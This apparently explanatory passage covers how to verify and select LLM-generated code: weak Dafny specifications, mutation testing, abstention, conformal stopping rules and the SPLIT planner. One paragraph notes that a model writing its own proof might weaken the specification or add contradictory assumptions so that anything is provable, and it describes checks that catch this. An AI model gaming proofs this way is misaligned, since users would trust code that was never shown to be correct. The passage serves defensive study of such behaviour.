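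A perfect score doesn't prove that the checks are complete either, because the tester may not have planted the right fault. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) used mutation to test formal specifications. It also used a stricter method to identify weak specifications, which allow more than one result for the same input. Of the 324 specifications that had only a mutation score, 21 were weak even though the checks had rejected every mutant. Another 61 were strong but scored below 100%, because some mutants were equivalent.

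The crudest mutants, which replace the whole program with one that returns a default value such as 0 or an empty list, were the most efficient. They exposed 69% of the weak specifications in the sample but made up only 0.6% of the mutants the full method generated. A user with little time can start by checking whether the specification rejects a program that only returns a default value.

### What a proof settles

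*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides verified code into the program, the specification and the proof that connects them. In a language such as Dafny, the specification has a precondition and a postcondition. A proof shows that the program finishes and satisfies the postcondition for every input that the precondition allows, so this check can't miss a failing input by chance.

A program with a valid proof can still fail to do what the user wanted if its specification is too loose. Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 Dafny programs with valid proofs and found that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) would also accept a program that gives different results from the original.

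One of these programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large to climb. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also has a valid proof. When the ladder's only rung is at height 463 and the climber's reach is 1, the original program returns 462.

The 85% figure overstates how often specifications are weak in practice, because the larger of the two benchmarks was designed to include a weak specification for each problem. But many specifications labelled strong were also weak. In the larger benchmark, where a language model wrote the specifications, this was true of 252 of the 359 labelled strong (70%) in files with a single program. In the smaller benchmark, where people assigned the labels, it was true of about one in ten.

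A weak specification can be correct. If the task is to find the position of the largest number in a list, and that number occurs twice, either position is a good answer. A strong specification can still be wrong. Suppose the specification for `largest` requires that, for every non-empty list, the result is in the list and no element is larger. This specification is strong because it allows only one result for each allowed input, and the `a[0]` translation satisfies it. But the proof doesn't cover the empty list, because the precondition excludes it.

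Real systems have had such gaps. IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny, ensured that it carried out each request exactly once. Silva and colleagues recount that the specification didn't require this, so other researchers could disable the protection and still get a valid proof.

Specifications may also be unfinished. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing definition or proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 49 definitions left as `sorry` in one collection of 62 Lean tasks, though most of its other Lean collections had none.

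When a model writes the proof as well as the program, it might weaken the specification or add an assumption that makes anything provable. *AxDafny* (2026) therefore checks for altered specifications and vacuous proofs. It also translates the verified programs into Python and runs them on held-out tests. Silva and colleagues look for contradictory assumptions by having Dafny try to prove a statement that is always false. If Dafny succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the original proof doesn't show that the program is correct.

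Proof checkers can reject correct programs too. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues had four models write short pieces of Java for 57 formal specifications, ten times each. The KeY verifier proved 67% to 79% of the results correct, depending on the model. Of the 643 failed runs, 87 contained correct code that KeY couldn't verify, all from a recursive factorial program.

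For 61% to 79% of the specifications, depending on the model, repeating the prompt made no difference because the ten runs either all succeeded or all failed. Kodetzki and colleagues conclude that harder tasks may need a better prompt or a simpler specification instead of more reruns.

### When to return nothing

If no output passes, the published search returns the one that violates the fewest properties. The alternative is to abstain, which means returning nothing and saying so. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and no program is worth 0. If the output is correct with probability r, returning it is better than abstaining when

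r > (1 − r) × c, or c < r / (1 − r).

Abstaining is therefore better when the penalty for a wrong program exceeds the odds that the output is correct. The table uses the made-up verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 15% of wrong ones.

| Output the search could return | Chance that it is correct | Return it if a wrong program costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Passing, model right 20% of the time | 60% | 1.5 |
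| Passing, model right 2% of the time | 11% | 0.12 |
| Rejected, model right 20% of the time | 3% | 0.03 |
| Rejected, model right 20% of the time, checks accept only 45% of correct outputs | 14% | 0.16 |

A rejected output is worth running only if mistakes are nearly harmless. The last row is less extreme because those checks reject more good code, which can happen when the properties they test concern loops and conditionals. The second row shows that abstaining can be right even when an output passes the checks.

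The calculation changes if a programmer will read the output before anyone runs it. Suppose writing the translation by hand takes 60 minutes, reading a draft takes 10, and repairing a usable draft takes another 20. If half of the rejected drafts are usable, starting from a draft takes 50 minutes on average, so returning the draft saves time. If only one in ten is usable, it takes 66 minutes, and abstaining is better. The two options take the same time on average when one draft in four is usable.

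Scoring rules often don't distinguish abstaining from answering wrongly. Iyengar counts both as failures. By that measure, filtering a coding agent's single patch did harm, because it lowered the solve rate by 7.4 percentage points. But without the filter, 67.5% of tasks received a wrong patch. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the filter is beneficial overall once it blocks wrong patches on more than 7.4% of tasks.

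Models also differ in how often they return nothing. Claude Opus 4.7 solved more of the tasks set by Kodetzki and colleagues than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 gave an empty answer in 124 of its 570 runs, compared with 30 for Claude. Among the answers that contained code, 7% of GPT-5.5's and 15% of Claude's were wrong, where correct code counts as correct even if KeY couldn't prove it. Claude is the better choice for a search on these tasks if there is a good verifier, though GPT-5.5 would return fewer wrong programs if there isn't one.

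### Stopping rules with a guarantee

A user with many similar tasks can choose a stopping rule by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) developed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee.

The method builds a set of candidate answers to each prompt. It repeatedly draws an answer from the model, discarding any answer whose estimated quality is too low or that is too similar to one already in the set. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. Three thresholds control these decisions.

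To choose the thresholds, the user runs the method on a set of calibration prompts and counts how often the final set contains no acceptable answer. Suppose the user wants this to happen on at most 10% of future prompts and accepts a 5% risk of approving a setting that fails more often. If the true failure rate were 10%, 100 prompts would produce four or fewer failures 2.4% of the time and five or fewer 5.8% of the time, so a setting qualifies with at most four failures. With no failures, 29 prompts are enough. Testing several settings raises the chance that a bad one qualifies by luck, so Quach and colleagues use separate data to choose an order beforehand, test the settings in that order, and stop at the first that doesn't qualify.

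The method was tested on X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 samples per prompt. Its average failure rate stayed within the target on all three.

This coverage guarantee means that the set probably contains an acceptable answer, but a search for one translation still has to pick the right member. The same test could instead bound how often a search returns a wrong program. Four wrong returns on 100 calibration tasks would support a limit of 10% of tasks. But if the search abstains on half the tasks, that limit allows up to 20% of the returned programs to be wrong.

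The guarantee has other limits:

- The calibration prompts must come from the same source as the future ones. A rule calibrated on short exercises may fail on large classes.
- It holds on average, not for each type of input. A 90% success rate could mean 98% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, if one task in six is hard.
- It relies on the judgment of what is acceptable. If weak tests label the calibration answers, the guarantee is about passing those tests. Labels that are too strict are safe, because they only overstate the failure rate.
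- It can't promise more than the model can deliver within the sample limit. TransCoder produced a correct Python translation among 25 candidates for only 69% of functions, so no stopping rule for those candidates could hold the failure rate below 31%.

If no setting qualifies, the method returns none. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes newer methods for calibrating related decisions, such as when to stop a model's reasoning or reject an agent's attempt.

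### Planning a search from a pilot

Calibration tells the user whether a search is reliable enough. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, instead chooses how to spend a fixed budget on models, attempts and checks. It works as follows:

1. The user runs a pilot, typically drawing 8 to 64 outputs from each model for each of a set of tasks, and labels each output as correct or wrong. The user also records whether the verifier accepted it.
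2. From these labels, SPLIT estimates how difficulty varies between tasks and how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong outputs. It also estimates how far different models fail on the same tasks and how far repeated checks make the same mistake.
3. For each affordable plan, it uses the formula for selection with an imperfect verifier to predict the share of tasks on which the chosen output will be correct.
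4. It picks the plan with the highest prediction.

One comparison counts a sample from an 8-billion-parameter model as 1 unit and a sample from a 70-billion-parameter model as about 8. With a limit of 4 units per task, a rule that always uses the larger model can't draw even one sample. SPLIT draws three samples from the smaller model and solves 36% of the mathematics problems.

Iyengar tested each method on tasks that weren't in the pilot and measured its regret, the number of percentage points by which it fell short of the best plan in hindsight. SPLIT's regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule had a regret of at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

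| Fixed rule | Setting where it did badly | Regret of the rule | Regret of SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | Mathematics, simulated verifier | 12.35 | 0.54 |
| Always use one judge call | Science questions | 2.58 | 0.02 |
| Always use nine judge calls | Science questions | 3.84 | 0.02 |
| Accept patches that score at least 0.5 | Coding agent | 2.62 | 0.33 |

These figures slightly overstate SPLIT's performance, because the method has several versions and the range uses a good one for each setting, while a user wouldn't know beforehand which to trust. On the coding agent's patches, the version that assumes the same verifier error rates on every task had a regret of 2.36 points, hardly better than the fixed threshold. Choosing between two versions automatically from the pilot gave a regret of 0.56 points, which is a fairer estimate for that setting.

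Fixed rules sometimes beat SPLIT. On programming-contest problems, always using the strongest model beat it by about half a point when large models cost little more than small ones. A simple fitted curve was also more accurate than SPLIT at predicting coverage and how often the top-scoring patch would be correct. SPLIT's lower accuracy matters less for planning, because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change which one looks best.

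The pilot has to use the models that the user will deploy. When Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest coding agents, every method badly underestimated the newer ones. A pilot also takes a lot of work. The contest experiment used 6,720 labelled programs, 32 from each of three models for each of 70 tasks. That makes sense for a company converting thousands of functions, but it is a lot for someone with one function to translate.

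SPLIT's objective treats a wrong output and no output as equally bad. A user who wants to avoid wrong programs can subtract a penalty for them, because the formula also gives the probability of selecting one. This is the chance that something passes minus the chance that the selected output is correct. The penalty would favour smaller budgets and stricter checks.

### What to report

Anyone who passes on a program found by such a search should say how they found it. For `largest`, a useful report might look like this (the numbers are made up):

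| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 7 of a possible 20, producing 3 different programs |
| Settings varied | Temperature, from 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Checks used for selection | Compiles, and returns the same values as the Java on 50 random lists |
| Score on those checks | 51 of 51, none vacuous |
| Checks held out | 50 new random lists and 6 chosen by hand, run once |
| Score on the held-out checks | 55 of 56; stops with an error on the empty list |
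| Decision | Not returned as a finished translation |

The report should give the number of attempts because programs that pass late in a search are less often correct. It should also state that the held-out checks were run once, so the reader knows the search didn't continue until a program passed them. The scores should be separate because a reader who saw only 106 passes out of 107 might dismiss the one failure as a rare slip, when it is the only test of the empty list.
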